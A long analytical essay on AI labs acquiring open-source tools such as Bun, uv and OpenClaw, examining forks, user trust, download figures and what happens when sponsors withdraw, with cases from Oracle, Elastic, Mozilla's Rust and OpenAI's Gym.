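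From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell whoever maintains it and share the code for any fix it has written. If FactoryAI found a flaw in Bun, it would have to tell Anthropic, but Anthropic would not have to warn FactoryAI of a flaw before a fix was public. The 24-hour rule wouldn't help FactoryAI much, since it applies only once there is reliable evidence of an attack. It would not have covered the PHP flaws in August, when researchers knew about the flaws but no attacks were known.

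## When a community can fork the project, and when it cannot

If FactoryAI doesn't want to wait for Anthropic's fixes to Bun, it can publish and maintain its own version. Bun's licence allows this, as do those of uv, Ruff and OpenClaw. Copying the code takes a minute, but somebody then has to maintain it for years.

### What a fork has to rebuild

GitHub's "fork" button copies a project into the user's own account. Most people use it to send in a change or to experiment. OSSInsight's *116,000 Stars in 8 Weeks* (2026) reports 65,718 such copies of OpenClaw by late March 2026. A separate project with its own maintainers and users, often called a hard fork, is much rarer.

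*Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) examined the forks, or copies, of failed GitHub projects, where a successor would have been most useful. The median project had 400 forks, but even the most popular fork of each project usually had few followers, and developers rarely used one to continue the original.

Suppose Marek, who has five hours a week for the work, forks Tablepull after Ines has ignored competitors' pull requests for a year. He has to rename it because the lab controls the trademark and the package name. He needs a system that builds and tests every release, an account on PyPI and a private address for security reports. Security researchers will keep reporting flaws to Ines, so he will often learn of flaws in the shared code only when she publishes the fixes. He also has to persuade thousands of programmers to replace a package they know with one they have never heard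 of.

Marek's fork will therefore struggle unless someone pays for more of his time, or for other people who know the code or can learn it. Users also need an easy way to switch and a reason that outweighs the trouble. His chances improve if the lab neglects the original. Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems in January 2010 is a good test of these conditions because developers forked three of Sun's open-source projects, with different results.

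### What happened after Oracle bought Sun

Hudson was a program that automatically builds and tests software. Kohsuke Kawaguchi wrote it at Sun and left a few months after Oracle bought the company. Late in 2010 the contributors wanted to move the project off Oracle's servers, and Oracle claimed the name. In January 2011 the contributors voted 214 to 14 to continue as Jenkins. Kawaguchi went with them, paid by CloudBees, a company that sold services around the software. Oracle kept Hudson going with help from another company, then gave it to the Eclipse Foundation, where it ended in 2017, by which time nearly everyone used Jenkins.

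Oracle employed most of the developers of OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. But Novell paid a team that had maintained a modified version of OpenOffice for years. In September 2010, outside contributors set up The Document Foundation and published a fork called LibreOffice, with support from Novell, Red Hat and others. When the foundation asked the public for €50,000 in starting capital, it raised the money in eight days.

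Ubuntu, Fedora and openSUSE, three popular versions of Linux, switched to LibreOffice within eight months of its fork from OpenOffice. Their users received it with the next upgrade without having to choose it. Oracle stopped selling OpenOffice in April 2011 and soon gave it to the Apache Software Foundation. Apache published only minor releases of OpenOffice for more than a decade after 2014, but many people have kept downloading it, probably because they remember the name.

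Forking the MySQL database had a less decisive outcome. Its co-creator, Michael Widenius, left Sun in early 2009, shortly before Oracle announced its bid, and several MySQL developers joined him at a new company that he largely funded. They built MariaDB, which was compatible enough with MySQL for most users to swap one for the other. Linux distributions took longer to switch this time, with Fedora and openSUSE making MariaDB their default in 2013 and Debian in 2017. MariaDB is now standard on much of Linux, but MySQL still has more users.

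Foster observes that successful forks of that period often had people from the original project behind them. That was true of all three forks here, so it can't explain why MySQL survived and Hudson didn't. MySQL probably survived because Oracle kept paying a large team to improve it, which gave users less reason to leave. OpenAI has promised to support uv, and if it does, uv's situation will be closer to MySQL's than to Hudson's.

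### Forks after a change of licence

Foster's study covers three more recent cases, in which a company moved its own project to a licence that is not open source. Elastic did this with the search engine Elasticsearch in February 2021; HashiCorp with Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers, in August 2023; and Redis with its project of the same name in March 2024. The forks are OpenSearch, OpenTofu and Valkey, respectively.

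Foster collected every commit to each project's main repository and worked out who employed the contributors. Some contributors listed an employer on their GitHub profile or used a company email address. Foster looked up the others by hand if they had made at least ten commits, or five in the smaller projects. The table shows the number of these regular contributors and their share of all lines added.

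| Project and period | People at the leading company | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before the change | 67 (96%) | 3 (under 1%) |
| Elasticsearch, year after | 65 (96%) | 2 (under 1%) |
| OpenSearch, first year | 7 at Amazon (80%) | 2 (7%) |
| OpenSearch, year to September 2024 | 40 at Amazon (63%) | 6 (11%) |
| Terraform, year before | 21 (93%) | 2 (under 1%) |
| Terraform, year after | 24 (90%) | 2 (under 1%) |
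| OpenTofu, first year | 10 at Spacelift (55%) | 21 (29%) |
| Redis, year before | 6 (80%) | 12 (12%) |
| Redis, six months after | 7 (75%) | 0 |
| Valkey, first six months | 13 at Amazon (18%) | 16 (60%, about half of it reformatting) |

The figures for OpenTofu and Valkey are a little high because they include everyone at any organisation with at least five commits in total. For example, they include two people at Samsung who made only five commits between them.

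Elasticsearch and Terraform lost almost no contributors, because they had hardly any from outside the companies that owned them. Redis lost all twelve of its regular outside contributors. Most of them moved to Valkey, where 18 of the 29 people had worked on Redis before. Foster's figures imply that Redis had about 590 commits in the year before the change and about 210 in the six months after it. Valkey had at least 441 in its first six months. Commits vary a lot in size, but Valkey clearly wasn't short of labour.

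OpenTofu is the most encouraging case for anyone who wants to fork a lab's project, because none of its contributors had ever worked on Terraform. More than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had signed a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reverse its decision, but 31 people at 11 organisations did the regular work, and Spacelift's employees wrote more than half the new lines. This suggests that most people who say they support a fork will never work on it.

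These companies had a commercial reason to pay for the work, because the new licences threatened their income. Amazon sold Elasticsearch as a hosted service, and Spacelift sells a service for running Terraform. Volunteers who maintain a fork are unpaid and can leave whenever they lose interest. But users of a company-backed fork may exchange one dominant company for another. Amazon owned OpenSearch until September 2024, when it gave the project to the Linux Foundation.

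The three cases also make forking look easier than it is, because Foster chose projects whose forks had lasted. Companies have relicensed about 18 open-source projects since 2018, and Foster found only two more lasting forks among them, both from the same licence changes at Elastic and HashiCorp.

A fork may also help people who never switch to it. Elastic began offering an open-source licence again in August 2024, and Redis did the same in May 2025, according to *Why Memory Components Fail* (2026). Competition from the forks probably contributed. But the maker of another database, InfluxDB, also returned to open-source licences without facing a well-known fork, so companies can have other reasons.

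### Could anyone fork uv?

When OpenAI announced the Astral deal, Willison quoted two developers who thought uv's users could leave if they had to. Creager, the Astral engineer, said the permissive licences made the worst case "fork and move on". Armin Ronacher, whose Python tool Astral had merged into uv, had called uv "very forkable and maintainable" in August 2024. But uv was only six months old then, and it presumably has a lot more code to maintain now.

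Python programmers were more divided in a forum thread on Willison's post. One wrote that a fork would need people who care about packaging, write fluent Rust and don't already work for Astral, and that this sounded like a very small group. Another thought there were hundreds of such people, perhaps a thousand. GitHub listed 536 contributors to uv, but only 57 accounts had made five or more commits. After removing two bots, Claude and nine people at Astral, the first participant counted at most 45 possible maintainers.

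Someone then asked the optimist whether he would maintain a fork himself. He had already copied the repository but hadn't worked out how to build uv. He said that if he ever did serious work on it, it would be to protect his own projects, and he might not publish it.

Valkey started with 18 people who knew the code, and OpenTofu with none, so 45 people is not a low number. It would be harder to find someone to pay them. Amazon had a business to protect, but few companies earn money directly from uv, and most could go back to pip, Python's standard installer. In a Lobsters discussion of Willison's post, one commenter expected businesses to pool their money through a foundation if OpenAI broke uv.

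That seems plausible if OpenAI did something drastic, such as closing later versions. Each company would then have to decide whether to accept the new terms, as Terraform's users did. If the Astral team instead spent a little more time on Codex each month, no company would have to make that decision, and each might reasonably tolerate the gradual shift for another year.

Another participant in the forum thread argued that if forking were a real option, OpenAI would have forked uv instead of buying Astral. The argument helps explain what OpenAI wanted, since a fork would not have brought it Astral's engineers, but it is weaker support for the claim that nobody else could maintain uv. Users would only need a team good enough to keep uv working, which is less than OpenAI paid for.

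For now, a fork of uv would probably be worse than the original. A commenter in a thread about OpenAI's announcement pointed out that Astral was putting in far more paid development time than any fork could get. No maintained fork seems to have appeared since. The same is probably true of Ruff, which Python programmers could more easily do without.

A fork of uv would also need a source for Python itself. When a user needs a particular version of Python, uv downloads a prebuilt copy from python-build-standalone, a project that Astral also maintains and other tools use. A participant in the thread on OpenAI's announcement had been leading work since October 2025 to bring these builds under Python's own developers. If that work succeeds, a fork won't have to maintain the builds itself.

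Python's volunteers could also copy uv's ideas into the tools they already control. A pip developer listed what pip would need to catch up, including a better cache, faster handling of version numbers and installation from standard lock files, which record the exact packages a program uses. Work on several of these had begun. The volunteers can't reuse much of uv's code, because pip has to ship as a single package that works on every system, and compiled Rust has to be built separately for different systems. But they would be improving programs they know well instead of taking over a large, unfamiliar one. Many users would probably find this easier than moving to a fork, especially if their projects follow shared standards and contain few uv-specific settings.

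### Forks of Bun and rivals of OpenClaw

Bun has at least two forks, which their developers announced on a Zig forum in July 2026, shortly after Sumner explained the move to Rust. Anthropic had owned Bun for seven months by then. The developers seem to have minded the move to Rust more than Anthropic's ownership.

*Cruller* (2026) describes the smaller fork. Its developer, who goes by solenopsys, kept only the parts of Bun that run finished JavaScript on a server and removed the package installer, the test runner and much else. Programmers are meant to keep using Bun for development. Solenopsys said that one person could not maintain all of Bun, and later reported in the *Cruller* thread that the reduced version was running stably in production. A lone developer can apparently sustain a fork by dropping most of the original's features, but this one still relies on Bun for everything it dropped.

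The other fork, *Buz* (2026), is meant to replace Bun completely. Its developer, jazzzooo, deleted 11,000 lines of unused code and copied in the Rust version's tests, many of which the fork failed. Jazzzooo expected "a treadmill of keeping up with upstream" and hoped to match Bun 1.4.0 within weeks or months. By October, Bun had reached version 1.4.3. In July, the README for *Buz* warned of "numerous known, unpatched vulnerabilities" and told people not to use it in production.

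OpenClaw's best-known rivals are separate programs, not forks. OSSInsight compares four that their developers wrote from scratch: nanobot, ZeroClaw, PicoClaw and NanoClaw. All four existed by 13 February 2026, two days before Altman announced that Steinberger was joining OpenAI, so they can't have been a reaction to the announcement. Their developers mostly wanted something smaller. The core of nanobot's agent, for example, is 5,551 lines long, short enough for one person to read in an afternoon.

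All four were still active in October, according to *Lightweight Variants* (2026), an unofficial guide. None runs OpenClaw's plugins or reads its settings without changes, so anyone who switches has to set up their agent again. A true fork would avoid that at first, but OpenClaw changes very fast. Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, reports that the August release contained more than 16,000 pull requests from 933 contributors. Volunteers trying to keep a fork compatible would soon fall behind.

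### What coding agents make cheaper

Some programmers think AI has removed most of the work of forking. Willison wrote in August 2026 that the freedom to modify open-source code had mostly meant relying on other people to do it, since even experts rarely had the time. Now he asks an agent to download and build a project, and checks the result ten minutes later. David Crawshaw, whom he quotes, suggests that people who have customised a program have an agent fetch the original's latest changes every night, reapply their own changes on top, check that everything works and install the new version.

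Agents weaken one objection to a uv fork. In March the forum participants worried about finding enough fluent Rust programmers, but two months later Claude ported all of Bun's Zig code to Rust. A small team could now repair a lot of code it didn't write. A uv fork would also start from working Rust, so routine fixes should take much less work than that port did.

Agents save less effort on work that requires a decision. *Changing Devtools Is Cheap. Owning Them Isn't*, by an engineer who helped start the open-source tool Perfetto, gives the hypothetical example of someone who adds a "focus mode" to a program for comparing versions of code, to hide changes that don't matter. The original program is later updated to detect when a function has moved to another file. An agent can combine the two features without errors, but only the user knows whether focus mode should hide a moved function that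 also contains a small edit, and the question may come up in the middle of urgent work. At one large company, several teams made their own versions of Perfetto, and an engineer there is now trying to merge them again.

Agents also let the original project's developers change their code faster than a fork can follow. *AI slop is hard to fork* (2026) points out that maintainers used to have to reorganise an entire codebase by hand, so they rarely did. Now a maintainer can tell an agent to do it with a one-sentence request, and everyone with a modified copy has to repair theirs. Each hurried repair may introduce new bugs. Bun's port to Rust is an extreme case, because a fork of the Zig version can't use any of Bun's new Rust code without translating it first.

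A fork still needs people available to handle security. Suppose Ines fixes a flaw in a part of Tablepull that Gridpull has since rewritten. An agent could probably test whether Gridpull has the same flaw faster than Marek could. But the researcher who found the flaw reported it to Ines, so Marek learns of it when attackers do, on the day she publishes the fix. Someone also has to sort the reports sent directly to Gridpull. *The fork costs nothing now* argues that reviewing code, handling security reports and deciding what a project should refuse were always the demanding parts of open source. Its claim that agents make none of this easier goes too far, since agents now review code and sort reports at Bun and PHP, but a person still has to answer for the result.

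When copies are easy to make, a good fork may find it harder to win users' trust. In February 2026 ZeroClaw warned that a fork of its code, and a website using the ZeroClaw name, had nothing to do with the project. If anyone can produce a convincing copy of uv in an afternoon, careful companies will want to know who backs each one before they install it. They would probably look for a foundation or a well-known employer, and an agent can't supply either. A fork that relies on agents also still depends on the labs. Buz requires contributors to use a language model and rejects any change in which OpenAI's Sol or Anthropic's Fable finds a fault.

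In the longer run, agents could reduce the number of people able to lead a fork. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) argues that outside contributions are becoming more of a burden for maintainers to accept, and that maintainers may start choosing contributors through people they already know. Valkey's 18 former Redis contributors had learned the code by working on it as outsiders. At Bun, a bot now writes many of the small fixes that used to teach newcomers how the program works. OpenTofu's developers managed without such experience, but their employers paid them to learn.

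## What happens to users' trust and to adoption

Few people who dislike a deal will ever fork the project. Most can only complain, stop installing it or stop building products on it, and they may do one without the others. Suppose three hundred programmers criticise the lab online after it hires Ines, but nearly all of them keep using Tablepull because replacing it would take a week. Downloads still rise, because companies' test servers install a fresh copy every time somebody changes the code. Meanwhile, a payroll company that never commented decides to build its next product on something else. That decision may matter more to Tablepull than all the comments, but nobody outside the company would notice it.

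### What programmers said about Bun and Astral

Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were much more negative about the Astral deal than about the Bun deal. Boot.dev, in *The AI Land Grab Looks Familiar*, collected the comments on both announcements and had Claude Opus 4.6 sort them by tone. For Bun, 32% were positive, 33% neutral and 35% negative. For Astral, 13% were positive, 22% neutral and 65% negative.

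Boot.dev thinks Bun did better because programmers liked Sumner personally and because Anthropic had an obvious reason to look after Bun, since Claude Code depends on it. It also mentions Anthropic's better reputation, which improved further in early 2026 when the company clashed with the US government over military uses of Claude. That clash came too late to explain the comments on Bun, which mostly date from December. But it may have hurt OpenAI by the time of the Astral deal, because OpenAI had just signed its own agreement with the Pentagon.

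The percentages come from one forum, and people who comment on a sale are probably not typical users. Boot.dev doesn't mention having a person check the model's labels, and the model comes from Anthropic, one of the two buyers. Boot.dev also sells programming courses and adapted the article from a video, so it benefited from a striking contrast. Still, a 30-point gap in negative comments is too large for a few wrong labels to explain. People on Hacker News probably liked the Astral deal less, but many may have been judging OpenAI rather than predicting what would happen to uv.

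### Who left GitHub after Microsoft bought it

Microsoft completed its purchase of GitHub in October 2018. *FLOSS != GitHub* (Kula, Hata and Matsumoto, 2021) surveyed people who work on Linux and BSD, two families of free operating systems whose developers had long distrusted Microsoft. Of the 246 who answered, 138 (56%) had stayed on GitHub, 75 (31%) had a project that moved away, and 33 (13%) had never kept their projects there.

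Of the 75, 59% were sure the acquisition was the main reason for the move. That is about 44 people, or 18% of all respondents. The share among all GitHub users was surely much lower, because the researchers chose communities that were especially likely to object and posted the survey on forums and mailing lists, where the angriest readers had the most reason to reply.

Nobody seems to have counted how many people left GitHub in total. The questionnaire referred to 27 million users and the paper later cites more than 40 million, so new users must have far outnumbered those who left.

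People's stated expectations were also a poor guide to what they did. In the survey, 55% expected the acquisition to harm their GitHub projects and 56% stayed, so at least a tenth of the respondents must have expected harm and stayed. Some commented that they stayed because other developers could find them on GitHub, and because a project can easily copy its code to another site, but its old bug reports and pull requests don't move with it. Kula and colleagues wrote to 16 respondents a year later to ask whether they had changed their minds. Only four replied, and none had.

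### Why yt-dlp limited its support for Bun

The clearest case of a project reducing its support for Bun is yt-dlp, a program that downloads videos from YouTube and other sites. To do this, it has to run some JavaScript using a separate program, such as Bun or its competitors Node.js and Deno. In May 2026, within nine days of Sumner merging the Rust port, yt-dlp's developers announced that they would support only Bun versions 1.2.11 to 1.3.14.

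yt-dlp's *Bun support is now limited and deprecated* (2026) gives the developers' reasons. They set the lower limit for technical reasons unrelated to Anthropic. Versions of Bun before 1.2.0 ignore yt-dlp's lock file and could pull in a package that an attacker had tampered with. The developers set the limit slightly above 1.2.0 because they couldn't run their tests on some older versions.

The upper limit excludes the port, since 1.3.14 was the last version written in Zig. The developers wrote that Bun seemed to be becoming "fully vibe-coded", meaning that AI writes the code and people barely check it, and called this "a future headache that we'd prefer to avoid". They also marked Bun as deprecated. It still works within those limits, but they may drop it whenever supporting it becomes too much trouble.

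The announcement cites no specific bug in the Rust version and contains no objection to Anthropic's ownership. Early comments on Hacker News were divided. One person called the reason "purely speculative", and another replied that every choice of dependency is speculative. The reply seems right for yt-dlp, which could avoid the risk with little effort because it already supported Deno and Node.js. A company that had built its whole product on Bun would have had more reason to wait for the stable release and test it.

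The prediction has not held up especially well so far. By July, Sumner's team had fixed every bug it knew the port had caused, and according to Willison's post on the port, "barely anyone noticed" when Claude Code switched to the Rust version in June. However, yt-dlp's developers were worried about maintenance over several years, and it is too early to judge that. yt-dlp's page for its JavaScript component lists Bun as deprecated, with the same limits. Anyone who keeps version 1.3.14 for yt-dlp presumably misses the fixes Anthropic has released since.

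Other projects made the opposite choice. Cypress' *Bun Support* (2026) announced on 9 June that programmers could now use Bun to install and start Cypress, a tool for testing web applications. This is a smaller commitment than yt-dlp's, because Cypress doesn't need Bun to work. In July, Sumner also listed Vercel, Railway and DigitalOcean, which host other people's programs, among the companies with their own support for Bun.

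### Did Anthropic triple Bun's downloads?

Bun reported 7.2 million monthly downloads when it joined Anthropic. By July 2026, Sumner put the number at over 22 million, about three times as many. This increase alone doesn't show that developers trust Bun more now that a rich company owns it.

The two figures may not measure the same thing. The first is for Bun's "monthly downloads" and the second is for its "CLI", or command-line program, and neither post explains how Bun counts them. Public download counts from npm provide a partial check. Snyk, Socket's *bun* and DepScope, which are pages that track software packages, show how many times people and machines downloaded Bun from npm in a week. The dates in the table are approximate because they depend on which version of Bun was the latest when each site recorded its count.

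| Approximate date | Count | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | npm, one week (Snyk) | 282,000 |
| Late October 2025 | npm, one week (Socket) | 524,000 |
| October 2025 | Bun's own monthly figure | 7.2 million |
| May to August 2026 | npm, one week (DepScope) | 2.17 million |
| July 2026 | Bun's own monthly figure | Over 22 million |
| After 20 August 2026 | npm, one week (Socket) | 1.89 million |

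npm's 524,000 downloads a week come to about 2.3 million a month, less than a third of Bun's figure of 7.2 million. Its later 2.17 million a week come to about 9.4 million a month, compared with Bun's 22 million. Both of Bun's figures must include other sources, such as direct downloads from its own site. Bun could easily have counted the same sources both times, but if it added one in between, some of the apparent growth comes from the change in counting.

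Even if the figures are comparable, Bun was already growing fast before the sale. Its downloads rose 25% in October 2025. Growth then averaged about 15% a month as downloads went from 7.2 million to 22 million over eight months, so by this comparison Bun grew more slowly under Anthropic.

The npm counts suggest the reverse. They rose by about 13% a month between May and October 2025, and by about 19% a month over the following eight months or so. Supporters and critics of the deal could therefore each choose between the npm counts and Bun's own to suit their view. One month of data and two weekly readings are both a weak basis for a trend.

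Coding agents make the numbers even harder to interpret. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* lists 8.2 million weekly npm downloads for Claude Code and 1.5 million for OpenCode, both built with Bun. Claude Code includes Bun, so installing it doesn't add to Bun's npm download count. Many people therefore run Bun without having chosen it or being counted.

Agents also choose tools for the projects they write. In tests described in Amplifying's *bun*, Claude models picked Bun to install a project's packages in 27 of 135 cases (20%) and a competitor, pnpm, in 76. All three models tested chose Bun at the same rate, so the tests show no sign that newer versions of Claude favour Anthropic's own tool. But if agents start many more projects, Bun's downloads will rise without any programmer changing their opinion of it.

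Finally, one machine can account for thousands of downloads. A team that tests its code 40 times a day and installs Bun afresh each time adds about 1,200 a month. Amplifying's *npm downloads* shows an extreme case in early May 2026, when daily installs of Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million for a week and then fell straight back. The count also depends on which package is measured. Ecosyste.ms shows 53 million downloads in a month for bun-types, a package that describes Bun's features to other programming tools, which is more than twice Sumner's figure for Bun itself.

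### A fairer comparison, for Bun and for uv

Comparing Bun with a similar tool over the same months would remove some of these problems. Suppose Deno's npm downloads tripled between October 2025 and the following summer, while Bun's quadrupled. Causes common to both tools, such as more coding agents and more automated testing, would account for the tripling. Bun's downloads would be a third higher than if they had also tripled, and only that difference would need an explanation specific to Bun. Anthropic's ownership would be one of several possibilities.

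The data are too thin to show what happened to adoption. DevPick's *bun vs. deno* gives weekly npm downloads of 1.1 million for Bun and 37,700 for Deno, but a single reading can't show growth. Many people also install Deno without using npm, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Deno is also an imperfect comparison because some of yt-dlp's users may have switched from Bun to Deno.

The easily available download figures can't show whether users left uv after the deal. Willison's figure of 126 million monthly downloads for uv dates from around the announcement, Boot.dev's "hundreds of millions" covers all of Astral's tools together, and neither has a later figure to compare it with. A better test would compare uv with pip and Poetry, another package installer, in the months before and after March 2026. A later total for uv alone could mislead, because uv was growing quickly before the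 deal and could have kept growing even if the deal deterred some new users.

Counting new projects would probably work better than counting downloads. A project managed with uv normally contains a file called uv.lock, and one managed with Poetry contains poetry.lock, so someone could measure what share of the public Python projects started on GitHub each month have each file. A test server that reinstalls uv a hundred times a day would not affect the result. A fall in trust should also show up first in new projects, since their developers can choose another tool without replacing anything. The count would miss private company code, and it would still include projects where an agent chose the tool.

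### OpenClaw's rise and cooling

OpenClaw became famous before OpenAI hired its creator, Steinberger. Its first code dates from 25 November 2025, and by 15 February it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), according to Willison (2026). By 2 March it had 247,000 stars, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). That is an average of about 3,400 new stars a day in the two weeks after the hire, so the news didn't put people off immediately.

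Interest then cooled. Franzen reports that Google searches peaked in March and fell substantially by the end of August. Techzine found that OpenClaw's stars and website visits had levelled off since March. Machine Heart's *Can OpenClaw's Hype Survive After Downloads Halve and Daily Updates Spark Backlash?* also reported a fall in downloads.

However, many people seem to have kept using it. DepScope shows about 3.1 million npm downloads in one week when a June version was the latest. People search for a program when they first hear about it and usually star it only once, so searches and new stars would slow down even if every user stayed.

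Download counts can also be a misleading measure of adoption. The Next Web cites an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw in April. If that number had still been right in June, each copy would have accounted for about 23 downloads a week. The estimate may have missed most copies, but automatic installs and frequent updates probably explain part of the gap between copies and downloads. If OpenClaw's maintainers released updates half as often, downloads could fall sharply even if nobody stopped using it.

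The hire is a weak explanation for the cooling, because there are several others. The faulty April releases gave people a reason to stop using OpenClaw. Techzine reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also built similar abilities into their own products, which were easier to set up and cheaper to run. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall* attributes the cooling to agents that failed unpredictably on longer tasks, and then to a sudden rise in what users had to pay for models.

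### Whether rival labs punished OpenClaw for the hire

OpenClaw has no model of its own, so its users need access to one from a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. They can pay for what they use through the company's API. Until early 2026, many instead connected a monthly subscription, which was far cheaper for anyone whose agent ran all day.

Google restricted this first. Around 12 to 14 February, people who had connected their subscriptions to OpenClaw or OpenCode began losing access to Antigravity, Google's coding platform. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that they got no warning and that some were paying $250 a month. According to VentureBeat, Google said this use had overwhelmed the service for other customers. It restored everyone's access on 27 February but kept the rule. PiunikaWeb notes that the updated rule names Claude Code as well as OpenClaw and OpenCode.

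Anthropic followed on 4 April, when it stopped subscribers from using their normal allowance with OpenClaw. It planned to extend the rule to all similar tools within weeks. Subscribers could still run Claude in OpenClaw if they paid by usage, which some said cost them 10 to 50 times as much. The Next Web estimates that one busy copy of OpenClaw could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing a day, while the most expensive affected subscription cost $200 a month.

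Steinberger had been at OpenAI for seven weeks by then. He and Morin had tried to talk Anthropic out of the change and, by their account, delayed it by only a week. He accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. A few days later, Anthropic suspended his Claude account for several hours over "suspicious" activity. An Anthropic engineer replied that the company had never banned anyone for using OpenClaw, according to dev.ua, which cites TechCrunch.

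There is no direct evidence that the hire caused the restriction, and the order of events mostly suggests that it didn't. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall* reports that Anthropic had made a similar block in January, before Steinberger took the job. Google's suspensions began at about the time he announced his move, or slightly earlier, and Google's rule also covers Anthropic's agent. Still, the timing looks suspicious, and Anthropic did benefit, because Claude Code stayed within the normal subscription.

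Anthropic's technical explanation is also plausible. VentureBeat (2026) explains that Claude Code reuses text the model has already processed, which saves computing power, and that tools like OpenClaw often didn't. The same conversation could therefore cost Anthropic more when it came through OpenClaw.

Anthropic relaxed its position while Steinberger was still at OpenAI. In May it announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit, worth $20 to $200, for outside agents. Many users complained that this bought far less than their old allowance. Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, the day it was due to take effect. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) stated that use through third-party apps "still" counted towards the normal subscription limits. An October update repeats this for Anthropic's own developer tools but doesn't mention third-party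 apps.

Conductor is the best check on whether Anthropic singled out OpenClaw. It was still an independent company in May, with no known tie to OpenAI, and the credit plan applied to it on the same terms as OpenClaw. If Anthropic had wanted to punish OpenClaw for Steinberger's new job, it could have treated Conductor better. Anthropic seems more likely to have wanted to limit the cost of all outside agents and give Claude Code an advantage. It may have started with OpenClaw because it was the largest, though the hire could have made Anthropic less willing to negotiate.

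## What happens when the company loses interest

Most complaints about these deals concern what a lab might do with a tool, but a lab may also stop paying for it. Companies have stopped funding open-source work many times, and OpenAI has done so with one of its own projects.

Suppose a lab has employed Ines for two years to work on Tablepull. It might lay her off to save money. Her manager might ask her to help with the agent product for one quarter, and then for another. The lab might drop the product that needed tables from PDFs. Or its engineers might write a private table reader that does only what the lab's own agent needs. That used to be expensive, but judging by Claude's port of Bun, a lab could probably now replace a tool of Tablepull's size at a cost it would barely notice.

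Only the layoff is likely to make the news. In the other cases Ines still has a job and GitHub still lists her as the maintainer, so users find out slowly, from unanswered bug reports.

### Why the project looks healthy until then

Before the lab's decision, Tablepull looks healthier than ever. Ines publishes a release every two weeks and answers most bug reports within a day. Marek has cut his hours from five a week to one because there is little left for him to do. The usual signs of a healthy project mostly measure how much the lab is spending on it. Someone deciding whether to rely on Tablepull would learn more by counting the reviews and releases done by people the lab doesn't pay.

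A company can withdraw a whole team from a project in a day, whereas volunteers tend to leave one at a time. Withdrawals are also common. *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Németh and Wachs, 2025) cites research on OpenStack which found that more than half of the companies that joined in one version later left. OpenStack had many other companies to carry on the work, but Bun and uv each have only one company behind them.

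### Mozilla's exit from Rust

Rust, the programming language used to write uv and now Bun, began in 2006 as a Mozilla employee's personal project. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, assigned several developers to it from 2009 and had a core team of nine by the first stable version in 2015. On 11 August 2020, with its revenue under pressure, Mozilla laid off many of the people who worked on Rust.

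Németh and Wachs used the layoffs to measure how a main sponsor affects everyone else. They studied open-source libraries written in Rust, not the language itself. Their data covers nearly all the libraries in Rust's package manager from January 2019 to February 2021, with about 2 million commits by 25,413 developers to 24,245 libraries.

For weekly counts such as commits and new developers, they used an event study, which compares trends before and after an event, much as Walden did for OpenSSL. They also adjusted for the month so that a drop in activity at Christmas would not be mistaken for an effect of the layoffs.

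Weekly commits fell by 9% at once, and their growth slowed from about 0.9% a week to 0.3%. By the twentieth week, commits were an estimated 19% below their old trend, and the numbers of new developers and new projects were each more than 20% below theirs. The numbers of departing developers and abandoned projects did not change significantly, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest change.

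The loss of commits from Mozilla's developers explains very little of this decline. The 92 Mozilla developers the researchers could identify made 1.1% of all commits in the first half of 2020, so even if all of them had stopped, the total would have fallen by only about 1%.

To find out who had slowed down, Németh and Wachs linked any two developers who had each contributed at least four times to the same project before the layoffs. They counted the steps from each developer to the nearest Mozilla developer. Someone who had worked on a project with a Mozilla developer was one step away, and someone who had worked with that person but with no one at Mozilla was two steps away. The percentages in the table follow from the coefficients of their model.

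| Group | Developers | Immediate change in commits | Gap from the old trend after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had used a Mozilla email address | 99 | −44% | No significant gap |
| One step away | 1,251 | −17% | −22% |
| Two steps away | 3,245 | −16% | −35% |
| Three or more steps away | 4,374 | −27% | −50% |

The Mozilla developers recovered within 20 weeks, while people with the weakest ties to them slowed down most. Németh and Wachs conclude that Mozilla's backing had signaled that Rust was good and would last. Without that signal, people who already knew Rust well still had reasons to stay, but those choosing a language for a new project could easily pick another. Developers who worked mainly in office hours seemed as discouraged as those who worked mainly at night or on weekends.

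The pattern by distance is probably weaker than it looks. Everyone in the table was active before the layoffs, so each group could only shrink afterward, and some decline would have appeared even if Mozilla had kept its whole team. The figures for all of Rust don't have this problem, because they include newcomers. The more distant developers had also contributed less before the layoffs, with a median of 23 commits compared with 42 for those one step away, and less active contributors presumably leave sooner.

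Those figures are weak for a different reason, since they come from one event with no comparison group. The pandemic may have given programmers more free time in spring 2020, which would have made the earlier trend unusually steep. Comparing Rust with another young language over the same months would help separate the two effects. The researchers also built a simulation that reproduces the fall in newcomers, but it adds little evidence because they programmed the sponsor to attract newcomers.

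Rust was also better able than most projects to cope with losing a sponsor. Many companies already used it by late 2020, and Németh and Wachs suggest there were enough Rust jobs to absorb many of the people Mozilla had laid off. In February 2021 Amazon, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Mozilla announced the Rust Foundation, which took over the language's trademarks and domains. The researchers say it is hard to know what would have happened if Mozilla had left in 2017. If Anthropic dropped Bun, losing almost everyone who maintains it would matter more than discouraging newcomers.

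### How OpenAI's Gym became Gymnasium

OpenAI released Gym in 2016 as a toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives for its actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot. Gym gave all environments the same few commands, so a researcher could test one learning program on many of them without rewriting it. By October 2022, people had installed Gym more than 43 million times, and more than 32,000 projects on GitHub used it.

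OpenAI put few resources into Gym after its release, according to the Farama Foundation (2022), a non-profit that grew out of the team that later took Gym over. Maintenance gradually declined and had stopped by late 2020. The foundation doesn't give OpenAI's reasons. OpenAI's research was shifting towards language models around that time, so it may have needed Gym less.

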